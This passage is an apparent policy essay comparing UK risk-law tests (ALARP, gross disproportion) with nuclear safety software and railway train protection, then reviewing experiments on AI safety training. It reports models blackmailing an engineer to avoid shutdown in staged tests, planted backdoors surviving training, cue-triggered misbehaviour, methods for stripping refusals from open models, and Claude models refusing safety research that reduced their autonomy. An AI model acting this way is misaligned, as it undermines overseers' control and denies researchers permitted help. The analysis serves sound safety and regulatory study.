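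The case is stronger for measures that limit what a model can do, whatever it produces. Engineers in other industries have long restricted access to dangerous controls, kept independent cut-outs and required a second person to approve hazardous steps. These practices are relevant to AI, and engineers know something about how they fail. For example, a person who has to approve hundreds of a model's actions a day may stop reading them. So a company that uses AI can already find good practice for the equipment and procedures around the model, but much less for the model's safety training.

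ONR acknowledges that good practice is "less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances". In those circumstances, good practice is only a starting point, and the company has to make a more detailed case from first principles. A developer that relies on refusal training would therefore have to produce evidence that the training works, which nobody yet has.

### How a common safeguard could become the standard

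A mitigation could become accepted practice before anyone has shown that it works. RLHF is a plausible candidate, because developers have a commercial reason to use it whether or not it makes their models safer. Standards writers look at what leading companies do, and would find RLHF at almost all of them. Once it appeared in official guidance, an inspector would have a reason to accept it.

If RLHF became accepted good practice, replacing it might be difficult. When a company departs from accepted good practice, ONR may ask for evidence that the alternative reduces risk equally well, and it does not usually accept a lower standard of protection. A developer with a promising new training method could not show that it matched RLHF if nobody knew how much risk RLHF removed.

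There is some protection against this. ONR expects to review good practice regularly as knowledge and technology change, and the courts need not defer to a code that has fallen behind the science. A regulator could also accept a mitigation as a minimum without treating it as sufficient, or accept it for a fixed period while developers collect evidence.

A case from the nuclear industry shows the risk of copying a practice into the wrong setting. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes how Hitachi-GE, a reactor manufacturer, sought British approval for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a rule from Sizewell B that limited lifts to 30 centimetres, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One of the alternatives they discussed needed a 230-metre ramp, and some would have increased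 the risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. This is the review's own account, and the review does not publish the evidence behind its case studies.

AI regulators could make a similar mistake by requiring every model to pass tests designed for chatbots. A company that adapted a model to read medical scans might spend heavily on refusal training that its product hardly needed and pay less attention to wrong diagnoses.

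### The case against gross disproportion

John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led the taskforce that produced the nuclear review. The taskforce reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Fingleton blames the way companies and regulators apply ALARP more than the principle itself. Their approach "sometimes functions as a ratchet", with each new plant setting a higher standard for the next even if the risk has not grown.

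Companies often add controls because they expect it to be easier than arguing with the regulator. Hitachi-GE added expensive air filters to its reactor design, which cut the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

Fingleton's clearest numerical example is ONR's radiation target for people living near a nuclear site. ONR began with the risk HSE considers broadly acceptable, a one in a million chance of death a year. It then used the standard assumption that a person's chance of fatal cancer rises by 5 percentage points per sievert of radiation, however small the dose. Dividing 0.000001 by 0.05 gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives 135 times as much, about 2.7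 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

Scientists disagree about whether such small doses do any harm, so the target rests on a cautious assumption about an effect that is hard to measure. A company that then applies a disproportion factor adds a second layer of caution. An AI developer could do the same. If it doubles its best estimates of likelihood, severity and efficacy to be safe, and then applies a factor of 10, it will accept measures that cost up to 80 times their expected benefit (2 × 2 × 2 × 10). It could avoid this by making its estimates as realistic as possible and relying on the factor for caution, but that requires a realistic estimate of efficacy.

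Fingleton also objects to gross disproportion as a matter of law. He points out that the international bodies on radiation safety do not use the term, and he considers the British cases inconsistent, citing Lord Mance's remark in *Baker*. He wants the government to replace it with a test of what is proportionate, having regard to six factors:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
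- the degree of harm and the number of people it might affect
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from ministers or regulators
- whether the measure might prevent or limit a desirable activity

The list leaves out how well the measure works. Inspectors would presumably still consider this, since a useless measure can hardly be proportionate. But a company or court that followed the wording literally would compare the cost with the whole risk, not with the part the measure would remove. Australian law avoids this problem by including the word "suitability". For AI mitigations, efficacy should be a seventh factor.

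The last factor on the list would help developers. ALARP does not currently account explicitly for benefits to society. Under Fingleton's test, a developer could argue that a strict classifier stops nurses and security engineers from getting useful answers. That is a fair point, but a developer could also use the same reasoning to resist almost any safeguard that delays a popular product.

The Fingleton review encourages companies to use cost-benefit analysis more. Nuclear engineers commonly calculate how much a safety measure reduces risk, but they seldom compare that reduction with what the measure costs. AI developers know what a mitigation costs but cannot estimate what it achieves. The review's criticism is mostly of precautions that engineers know to be nearly worthless, like the air filters, so it applies less well to a mitigation that might be nearly worthless or might prevent most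 of the harm.

### What the government has done so far

The UK government accepted all the review's recommendations in principle, but its detailed response of March 2026 was more cautious about this one. The government promised a statutory definition that would clarify gross disproportion rather than abolish it. It planned to consult on the wording by summer 2026 and said it would maintain protection for workers and the public. A definition limited to the nuclear industry would not directly change the test for AI developers, though courts and other regulators might take note of it.

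The response also promised that an expert panel would clarify by June 2026 what counts as a tolerable or broadly acceptable risk in the nuclear industry. The panel was not to change HSE's general framework or the standard assumption about low doses of radiation. HSE's review of its own ALARP guidelines is similarly limited.

Other planned legislation would create a Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators. It would also allow ONR to consider economic growth, climate change and national security. In its October 2025 guide, ONR takes the view that it cannot lawfully weigh matters such as the need for decarbonisation. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for completing all the reforms, if Parliament has time.

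Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. At the end of September, some of the promised clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late. ONR published a new policy on relevant good practice that month. In it, ONR stresses that good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement, and allows inspectors to draw on other industries. ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, the main guidance its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

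The US nuclear regulator has proposed going further than Britain by dropping a 50-year-old rule that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation specialist, who thinks the rule was a fair idea but forced companies to take ever stricter measures. She also finds the word "reasonable" ambiguous. The British proposal for a test of proportion would not remove that ambiguity, because people can disagree as much about what is proportionate as about what is reasonable.

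### The case for keeping the old test

The best argument for gross disproportion is that the company estimating a precaution's value also pays for it, while other people suffer most of the harm if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the £2 million monitoring system would remove 60% of a £5 million yearly risk, a benefit of £3 million. The developer, relying on a pessimistic study, estimates that it would remove only 30%, a benefit of £1.5 million. If the developer simply compares cost with estimated benefit, it leaves the system out, and society loses a net £1 million a year. A disproportion factor of 2 would correct the mistake, because the developer could then reject the system only if it cost more than £3 million.

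Such mistakes are more likely when the evidence is poor, because a company can choose from a wide range of defensible estimates. Nuclear inspectors can check an estimate against decades of engineering data, but an inspector who doubted an AI developer's figure for the effectiveness of refusal training would have little to check it against. A margin in favour of safety is therefore more valuable for AI than for the nuclear industry, which Fingleton examined.

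Fingleton's diagnosis also gives some support to the existing law. He writes that the framework can be "highly effective" if people apply it properly, and he attributes much of the trouble to fearful companies, a shortage of expertise and the rigid use of good practice. A new definition would not fix any of these. Companies that add unnecessary filters to avoid an argument might keep doing so under a test of proportion.

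The old test has drawbacks too. With a factor of 10, the developer must install the monitoring system even if it really removes only 5% of the risk, at a net loss of £1.75 million a year. That money might have paid for a better safeguard. A large factor also favours every mitigation equally, so it doesn't help a developer choose the good ones.

The outcome of any test that relies on judgement depends partly on who applies it. In November 2026 ONR's chief executive signed a letter to the Chancellor, on behalf of a new forum of nuclear industry leaders, that called existing regulation too slow. *Former nuclear chief inspector 'uncomfortable' with letter sent to chancellor* (Pashby, 2026) quotes a former chief inspector who does not believe a regulator can have "a shared purpose with the industry that it is regulating". This concern would be greater for an AI regulator, because it would have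 little independent evidence with which to challenge a company's opinion of its own safeguards.

### What the change would do when efficacy is unknown

A plain test of proportion roughly equals a disproportion factor of 1. The table compares it with a factor of 10 for mitigations at different prices. As before, the expected loss is £5 million a year and efficacy could be from 5% to 90%.

| Yearly cost of the mitigation | Plain proportion (factor of 1) | Gross disproportion (factor of 10) |
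|---|---|---|
| Up to £250,000 | Install | Install |
| £250,000 to £2.5 million | Open | Install |
| £2.5 million to £4.5 million | Open | Open |
| £4.5 million to £45 million | May leave out | Open |
| Over £45 million | May leave out | May leave out |

Under either test, the most expensive mitigation in the open range costs 18 times as much as the cheapest. The new test would settle some questions about expensive mitigations in the company's favour but raise new ones about cheaper mitigations, so it would not make the law any clearer about mitigations of unknown efficacy.

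In a British prosecution, the company has to prove its case, so it would normally lose when the answer is uncertain. If that rule stayed, developers would still have to install the mitigations in the middle rows under both tests. Changing the test would matter only for mitigations costing between £4.5 million and £45 million, which developers could then leave out. These might include large teams of human reviewers or long delays before a release. The choice of test would make little difference for cheap classifiers and simple monitoring.

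Another of Fingleton's recommendations could affect AI more if regulators extended it beyond the nuclear industry. He wants regulators to presume that any broadly acceptable risk is already ALARP unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise. A developer that claimed its refusal training removed nearly all the risk could then argue that it need not consider further safeguards, while one that admitted it did not know how much risk the training removed would have to keep looking for them. To avoid rewarding overconfidence, the regulator would have to apply the presumption only where the developer had good evidence that its safeguards worked.

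## Two earlier cases: nuclear safety software and train protection

British regulators have twice had to judge a major safety control without an agreed figure for how well it worked. Nuclear inspectors had to decide how far to trust software that shuts down a reactor, and they limited how much credit they would give any program. On the railways, regulators and ministers had to decide whether a system that stops trains at red signals was worth its price, and whether a cheaper, less effective one would do. Ministers eventually settled the question by regulation.

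### Software that shuts down a reactor

Sizewell B has two systems for shutting down its reactor in an emergency. The primary system uses computers in four channels and acts when two of the four agree. The secondary system uses no computers. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The regulator required its own assessment of both systems before the operator could load fuel (Hansard, 1991).

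An example with invented figures shows why the backup covers only the more common faults. Suppose the software fails once in 10,000 emergencies. With the software alone, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 years would go uncontrolled once in 10 million years, while a fault that occurs every year would go uncontrolled once in 10,000 years. Adding a backup that fails independently one time in 1,000 would reduce the rate for the yearly fault to once in 10 million years too.

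It was difficult to show that the software failed so rarely. A pump wears out, so engineers can measure how long pumps last and install a spare. Software fails because of design mistakes, which every copy shares, and a mistake can stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs occurs. Engineers can also build a bridge stronger than it needs to be, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software usually has no comparable margin.

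### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and testers run *n* independent trials that resemble real demands. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need enough trials that a program failing exactly that often would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

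This gives an *n* of about 46,000. If each simulated emergency took ten minutes, the trials would take about 320 days run back to back. A target ten times stricter would need ten times as many trials.

A single failure during testing makes the task harder. The testers could leave the program unchanged, but they would then need about 66,000 trials in total with no second failure. If they correct the fault, they can't add new trials to the earlier count, because the correction may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a correction except another long run without failures.

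They also express the limit in terms of running time. If an observer had no earlier opinion about a program and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Testers could demonstrate such a low failure rate sooner only if they had strong reasons to believe it before they began.

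Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. This less than fourfold improvement took an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

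Other evidence helps less than one might expect. If a company's methods have produced ten reliable programs out of ten, and nothing else is known about them, the chance that the next will be reliable is 11/12 (in general, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* out of *n*). A 1 in 12 chance that the program is unreliable is far too high for a reactor. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but the description may be wrong about the plant.

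### Claim limits and a different kind of backup

British nuclear guidelines dealt with this by limiting the reliability that operators could claim. By the early 1990s, the guidelines let nobody assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its test results. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) keeps this limit for any single computer-based safety system, though it allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

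Without a robust justification, however, an operator should claim a failure rate no better than about 3 in 10. To claim a lower rate, it needs two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means the developers followed good standards at every stage, from the specification to the tests on site. "Independent confidence-building" means a separate team examined the finished software, how the developers made it and the testing programme, preferably with different methods. If that team finds many faults, inspectors will doubt the production process too.

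ONR strongly recommends statistical testing but treats it as support for these arguments. The operator must also explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable, so the legal test still applies. If a plant needs two different protection systems for its most important safety functions and one uses computers, the other should not.

Inspectors also watch for operators who claim a large reduction in risk by combining several weak systems. The systems may share a hard-to-find fault that makes them fail together (a common-cause failure), so multiplying their miss rates is unsafe. ONR therefore expects operators to claim no better than about 1 failure in 10 for such systems combined in any one accident sequence.

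None of this measures the failure rate. A limit of 1 in 10,000 reflects what inspectors are willing to believe, and software that meets all the standards might still fail more often. Civil aviation regulators concluded that nobody could estimate software failure rates with enough confidence, so they also asked for good practice but set no numerical limit. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the necessary assurance. The British limit has the advantage that designers know from the start how much protection the rest of the plant must provide.

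The arrangement leaves room for judgement. The company seeking approval for a later reactor design, the UK HPR1000, identified "significant shortfalls" in the production of one of its computer platforms. ONR judged that the company had a suitable programme of work to correct them, and that the hardware-based secondary system was different enough to serve as a backup. *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025) reports that engineers are still studying how far strong independent checks can make up for weak evidence from a supplier.

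### The decision not to install automatic train protection

On the railways, everyone agreed that the best system worked. The dispute was about whether it was worth the money.

British trains already had a system that sounded a warning in the cab as the driver approached a red signal and applied the brakes if the driver did not respond. But a driver could cancel the warning and drive on. Automatic train protection (ATP) monitors the train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It would have prevented essentially all accidents in which a train passed a red signal, according to *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004), which grew out of work for a public inquiry. In the report's terms, its efficacy against these accidents was close to 1.

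After the 1988 Clapham Junction crash killed 35 people, the Hidden inquiry recommended ATP for much of the network. British Rail tried it on two lines. In 1994 it estimated that installing ATP everywhere would cost a net £759 million over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996). BBC News (1999) gave the cost as £14 million per life saved.

The government accepted advice that the costs of ATP "far outweigh the benefits", as the Transport Secretary put it in Hansard (1995). The accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, advised that other safety measures would probably save more lives for the money. It did not rule out ATP on particular routes or new high-speed lines.

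British Rail had left catastrophes out of its calculation because it had no agreed way to count them. The worst accident that ATP could have prevented, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people. British Rail admitted in its report that it was easy to imagine one that killed ten times as many.

The value of a life was also in dispute. Riddington and colleagues preferred £3.22 million, which they say British Rail and HSE had adopted, to the £1.34 million suggested by Railtrack, the owner of the tracks after privatisation. ATP cost a little over four times its benefit at the higher value and slightly more than ten times at the lower. These ratios are rough because the figures come from different years. On these figures, if the disproportion factor were 10, ATP would have been required at the higher value but narrowly not at the lower. If the factor were 2, ATP would not have been required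 at either value.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and crashed, killing seven people. The train had ATP equipment, but it was not in use. The older warning system was also off because of a fault that staff had reported but nobody had repaired. Dyer, in *The future for UK train protection systems*, describes evidence that the operator's warning equipment developed almost ten faults a week. ATP would have prevented the crash if it had been working, but its efficacy on that journey was zero for reasons unrelated to its design.

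In October 1999 a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, and the train collided almost head-on with an express. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit ATP. Railway Gazette reported that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, criticised the company's training of the driver but found its decision not to fit ATP "reasonable". Professor Andrew Evans, a specialist in transport safety, told BBC News after the crash that it had been correct to reject network-wide ATP.

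A crash does not prove that an earlier calculation was wrong. If £759 million and £14 million per life come from the same calculation, British Rail expected ATP to save about 54 lives over 20 years. The two crashes killed 38 people in just over two years. A long-run average of fewer than three deaths a year can easily include such a cluster when most of the deaths come from a few rare accidents. Asquith's rule in *Edwards* also requires an owner to weigh the risk before the accident.

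Riddington and colleagues argued that a single average hides this. They simulated 25 years of accidents on the line from Paddington to Didcot 1,000 times, using random numbers to decide when accidents happened and how many people each killed. The simulations included rare catastrophes. ATP was worth its cost in more than half of the simulations.

The result is a fair criticism of leaving catastrophes out, but a weaker one of the national decision, because the researchers chose this busy line knowing that Southall and Ladbroke Grove are both on it. A measure can be worthwhile there and still be poor value on a quiet branch line.

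### A cheaper system with a disputed efficacy

Railtrack turned to the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). One pair of radio loops on the track applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal. Another pair, placed before the signal, measures the train's speed and applies the brakes if it is too high. Regulations made in 1999, shortly before Ladbroke Grove, required ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS elsewhere.

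Engineers could calculate much of what TPWS would do. Signals usually have 200 yards of clear track beyond them. At the braking rate the designers assumed, a train that begins braking at the signal can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 46 mph or less. The speed check before the signal raises that limit to 74 mph. But trains could travel faster than 75 mph on about a third of the network, and many could not brake at the assumed rate. TPWS also did not fail safe, so a fault could leave a train unprotected without the driver knowing.

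The estimates of its efficacy differed partly because they measured different things. The 2002 figure comes from Hansard (2002), and the latest comes from the *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), published by the railway safety body RSSB.

| Who made the estimate | Share removed by TPWS | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Railtrack, 1999 | About 65% | Accidents caused by passing a red signal |
| Joint inquiry, 2001 | About two-thirds | Likelihood of deaths from passing a red signal |
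| Rail industry, 2002 | Over 80% | Risk that ATP would prevent |
| RSSB, 2024 | 60% | Risk from red signals, excessive speed and collisions with buffers |

Railtrack expected TPWS to cost about 20% as much as ATP. If ATP cost £14 million per life saved and prevented every relevant death, TPWS at 65% efficacy would cost 14 × 0.2 ÷ 0.65, or about £4.3 million per life saved. This would rise to £4.7 million at 60% efficacy and fall to £3.5 million at 80%. With a life valued at £3.22 million and a disproportion factor of 2, the break-even efficacy is about 43%. All the estimates were above that, so the decision did not depend on which was right.

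The rise in cost weakened the case for TPWS far more than any of the doubts about its efficacy. By 2001 the estimated cost of TPWS had passed £450 million, about 59% of the earlier figure for ATP. At that price and 65% efficacy, TPWS would cost about £12.8 million per life saved, nearly as much as ATP, which British Rail had rejected. The TPWS and ATP totals may not cover the same items, so the comparison is rough.

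Professor John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, and Lord Cullen held a joint inquiry into train protection and reported in March 2001. Some witnesses wanted to abandon TPWS and install the European Train Control System, a modern form of ATP, sooner. Dyer writes that Uff and Cullen had "considerable reservations" about how effective TPWS would be, but they kept it because cancelling it would not get the better system installed any sooner. TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall.

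They accepted that full protection would cost many times more than any cost-benefit analysis could justify. They thought such an analysis should be only one factor in the decision, and they also considered the public's horror at large train crashes. They recommended new regulations to require the European system on the fastest lines, because regulators could normally demand only what was reasonably practicable. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, calls train protection the best-documented case of railways adopting safety measures whose benefits are well below their costs.

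TPWS then made the better, European system harder to justify. TPWS would already have removed much of the risk, so an industry report in 2002 estimated that installing the European system on the inquiry's timetable would cost £75 million per life saved. The report, whose argument the government accepted, also warned that faster installation would push some passengers onto the roads, where more of them would die.

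### What the accident record showed

Trains passed red signals 771 times in 1994/95, 596 times in 1999/2000 and 288 times in 2023/24. The fall is weak evidence of how well TPWS works, because TPWS usually acts after a driver has made the mistake and the number was already falling before TPWS was introduced. Evans found that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre had also been declining, by about 5.5% a year since 1967.

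Fatal accidents would be a better measure, but there were too few of them. Before TPWS, passing a red signal led to fewer than one fatal accident every two years, or fewer than five a decade. Even from five, a 65% reduction would leave about 1.8 and an 80% reduction would leave one, and ten years of records could hardly distinguish between the two. The record supports the view that TPWS helped, but the 60% estimate must depend heavily on a model of the risk.

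Some of the danger remains. RSSB classed 71 of the 288 incidents in 2023/24 as potentially significant or severe. Slippery rails contributed to collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in 2024, and a system that applies the brakes is less useful when the wheels slide. TPWS covers about 40% of the network, mostly where the risk is highest. The European system will take at least another 30 years to install, and the plan is not yet fully funded. Thirty-five years after the Hidden inquiry, one aim of RSSB's strategy is to agree what is reasonably practicable in the meantime.

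### Applying the two cases to AI models

An AI developer can run 46,000 trials much more easily than a nuclear engineer can, because a program can send the requests, but someone still has to recognise the harmful answers. If that grader misses half of them, the developer needs about 92,000 trials for the same result.

Running more trials does not make them independent. Suppose testers write 460 harmful requests and reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the testers have in effect run only 460 trials, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Counting each version as a separate trial would overstate their evidence a hundredfold.

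The formula also holds only if future demands resemble the tests, and they no longer do once attackers find a wording that works and share it. A model that failed 1 in 10,000 tests could then fail nearly every time for anyone who uses that wording, even though the model has not changed.

A reactor's protection software can stay the same for years, and the operator has to justify any change, whereas an AI developer may replace its model every few months or retrain it to block a new attack. The old test results may not apply to the new version. The developer can automate some of the testing, but repeating the same requests will mainly show whether it has fixed the weaknesses it already knows about.

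A regulator could borrow the idea of a claim limit more directly. In the earlier example, a developer could release its model only if a monitoring system removed 90% of the risk. If a regulator applied ONR's starting figure of 3 failures in 10, the developer could claim only a 70% reduction and could not release the model without better evidence. If the developer added several more weak safeguards, the limit of 1 in 10 on their combined failure rate would let it claim the 90% it needed but no more, however many it added. An AI regulator would have less experience to base such limits on, but it could start by allowing only small claims of risk reduction and allow larger ones as evidence improved.

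The two kinds of evidence ONR requires are only partly suited to AI. An independent team can check a developer's training data, records and tests, but it cannot check a language model against a detailed specification, as it could with shutdown software, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

Some uses allow a different kind of backup, such as a conventional cut-out in a chemical plant. But no cut-out can take back a model's explanation of how to make a weapon. A classifier may miss the same requests as the main model, because it may have learned from similar data. Restricting access to the model is a more independent safeguard, though it also keeps out people with good reasons to use it.

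The 1999 railway regulations prohibit operators from running a train with its protection system out of service, as happened at Southall. A regulator could likewise forbid developers to run a model while its monitoring or classifier is switched off. Inspectors could enforce that rule without knowing whether the safeguard removes 60% of the risk or 80%, provided they had already decided it was worth having.

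## Experiments on safety training

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published experiments in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned models that only continued text into assistants whose answers people preferred. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that bad behaviour they had planted in a model could survive safety training. Later experiments have mostly examined how far improvements extend beyond the situations used in training.

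Researchers can train two copies of a model differently and compare their test scores. This is a cleaner comparison than the railways had when they judged TPWS from the accident record, but the scores still don't measure the training's efficacy.

### From chat to agentic tasks

Developers first used RLHF on chatbots. Models now also do agentic tasks, in which they use tools and take many actions in a row, often with nobody checking each step. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in fictional agentic scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the data that Anthropic had used to teach them good behaviour was ordinary chat without tools, and the researchers now think this was largely why the models behaved this way.

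The first experiments used "honeypots", staged scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

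The fall from 22% to 1%, an apparent efficacy of 95%, shows how well the model had learned one type of test. Training on these scenarios did not improve its results in a broader automated audit that used different situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

A different dataset, made up of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did better. Sonnet 4 trained on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations did as well on the honeypots as when it was trained on 85 million tokens of honeypots, and it had the best overall audit result of the models compared. The quality of the data mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

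This experiment lets developers rank the two datasets for the reasonably practicable test, even though nobody knows how much real risk either removes. A developer choosing between them should use the advice conversations, which need less data and have wider effects. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they leave out.

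Anthropic had found the same difference between chat and agentic work in a November 2025 study. Models that had learned to cheat on programming exercises began to misbehave more widely, and RLHF then corrected this in chat but less so in agentic tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one case of a general problem, in which a model behaves well unless something in the request resembles the data that taught it to behave badly.

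In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the question "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. In another, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. Telling it to lay out its answer like code raised this to 25%.

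If one in ten real requests contained such a cue, GPT-4o's overall rate would be nearly 3%, about seven times its rate on the standard questions. A developer that did not know about the cue would have no reason to test for it.

Training on good conversations after the bad code worked better. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time with the cue, which was still about ten times its rate without the cue. Later safety training can therefore remove much of a problem, including the part that standard tests miss. These were small, artificial experiments with deliberately bad data, so they show that a clean test result can mislead, but not how often it does.

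*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both kinds learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks much less well. The paper attributes this partly to the complicated way safe behaviour depends on the task. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is competent at a new task is also safe at it.

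### Broader kinds of training

OpenAI has had some success with training that aims at general good conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented a model's ordinary training with a small number of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computing.

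The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, cheating, harmful advice and other problems. If the training had no effect and the benchmarks were independent, a result this good would have a probability of less than one in a million. The benchmarks overlap, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Even when all the extra conversations were about health, the model improved on tests of cheating and deception in other fields.

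This is good evidence of some effect beyond the training cases. It is not an efficacy figure, because the number of benchmarks that improved does not measure how large the improvements were or how much harm each would prevent. The model also resisted later attempts to train it to give bad medical advice, but in that test the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), so ordinary training may explain part of the resistance.

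A similar idea failed in another OpenAI experiment, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems choosing to behave well, a second copy on documents about AI systems choosing to behave badly, and a third on neither. The first copy gave the best answers on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic chat tests the first two copies scored much the same, and on agentic tasks there was no significant difference among the three. On several tests, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

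Anthropic got a much better result from documents. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on material about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI characters. The two companies' documents, models and other training all differed, so their results do not contradict each other. But a regulator would find it hard to recognise "training on documents about good behaviour" as relevant good practice, because the evidence supports only particular versions of it.

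The same training step can have different effects on two models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how each should behave, then gave both the same safety training. The models ended up with different values. A developer that changes an early stage of training would therefore need to measure the effect of the later stages again.

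Other results limit what developers can claim for such methods. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that synthetic documents did not protect models from the wider misbehaviour that follows when they learn to cheat. Anthropic has also used AI agents to devise safety training, but did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. It regards its automated tests as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

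### Refusal training

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), the newest work on refusal training, examines why refusals are easy to remove. It used OLMo-2, a small open model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does). Many refusals in the model's training data began with the same few words. Training on these refusals changed the model's internal signals in only a few directions, so somebody with a copy of the model could find the main direction and suppress it. Refusals with more varied openings were harder to suppress, although according to the paper, variety is unlikely to be a complete defence.

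*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stronger remedy. Researchers find the mechanism that makes a model refuse, switch it off, and train the model to refuse without it. They can then repeat the process with the new mechanism.

These papers help to rank the options. Varying the wording of refusals costs almost nothing, so a developer of open models would struggle to justify not doing it. But someone who uses a model only through the developer's website cannot switch off a mechanism inside it. Cleverly worded requests are the greater danger for such models, and showing that a model resists one kind of attack does not show that it resists the other.

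For models that anyone can download, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this type with several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. In the paper's experiments on small models, 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so 500 would take less than an hour. Refusal training by itself should therefore count for almost nothing against a skilled person with a copy of the model, though it may still stop people who would not take the trouble to remove it.

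Refusals can also reduce safety. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked four models to act as research assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, especially research that would reduce a model's autonomy. The study did not trace these refusals to any particular training. If refusal training slows a developer's work on other safeguards, the developer should subtract that harm from the training's benefit.

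### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. For some, they first filtered out documents on biology that might help somebody make a weapon. The simpler filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8% to 10% of the total. A second version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

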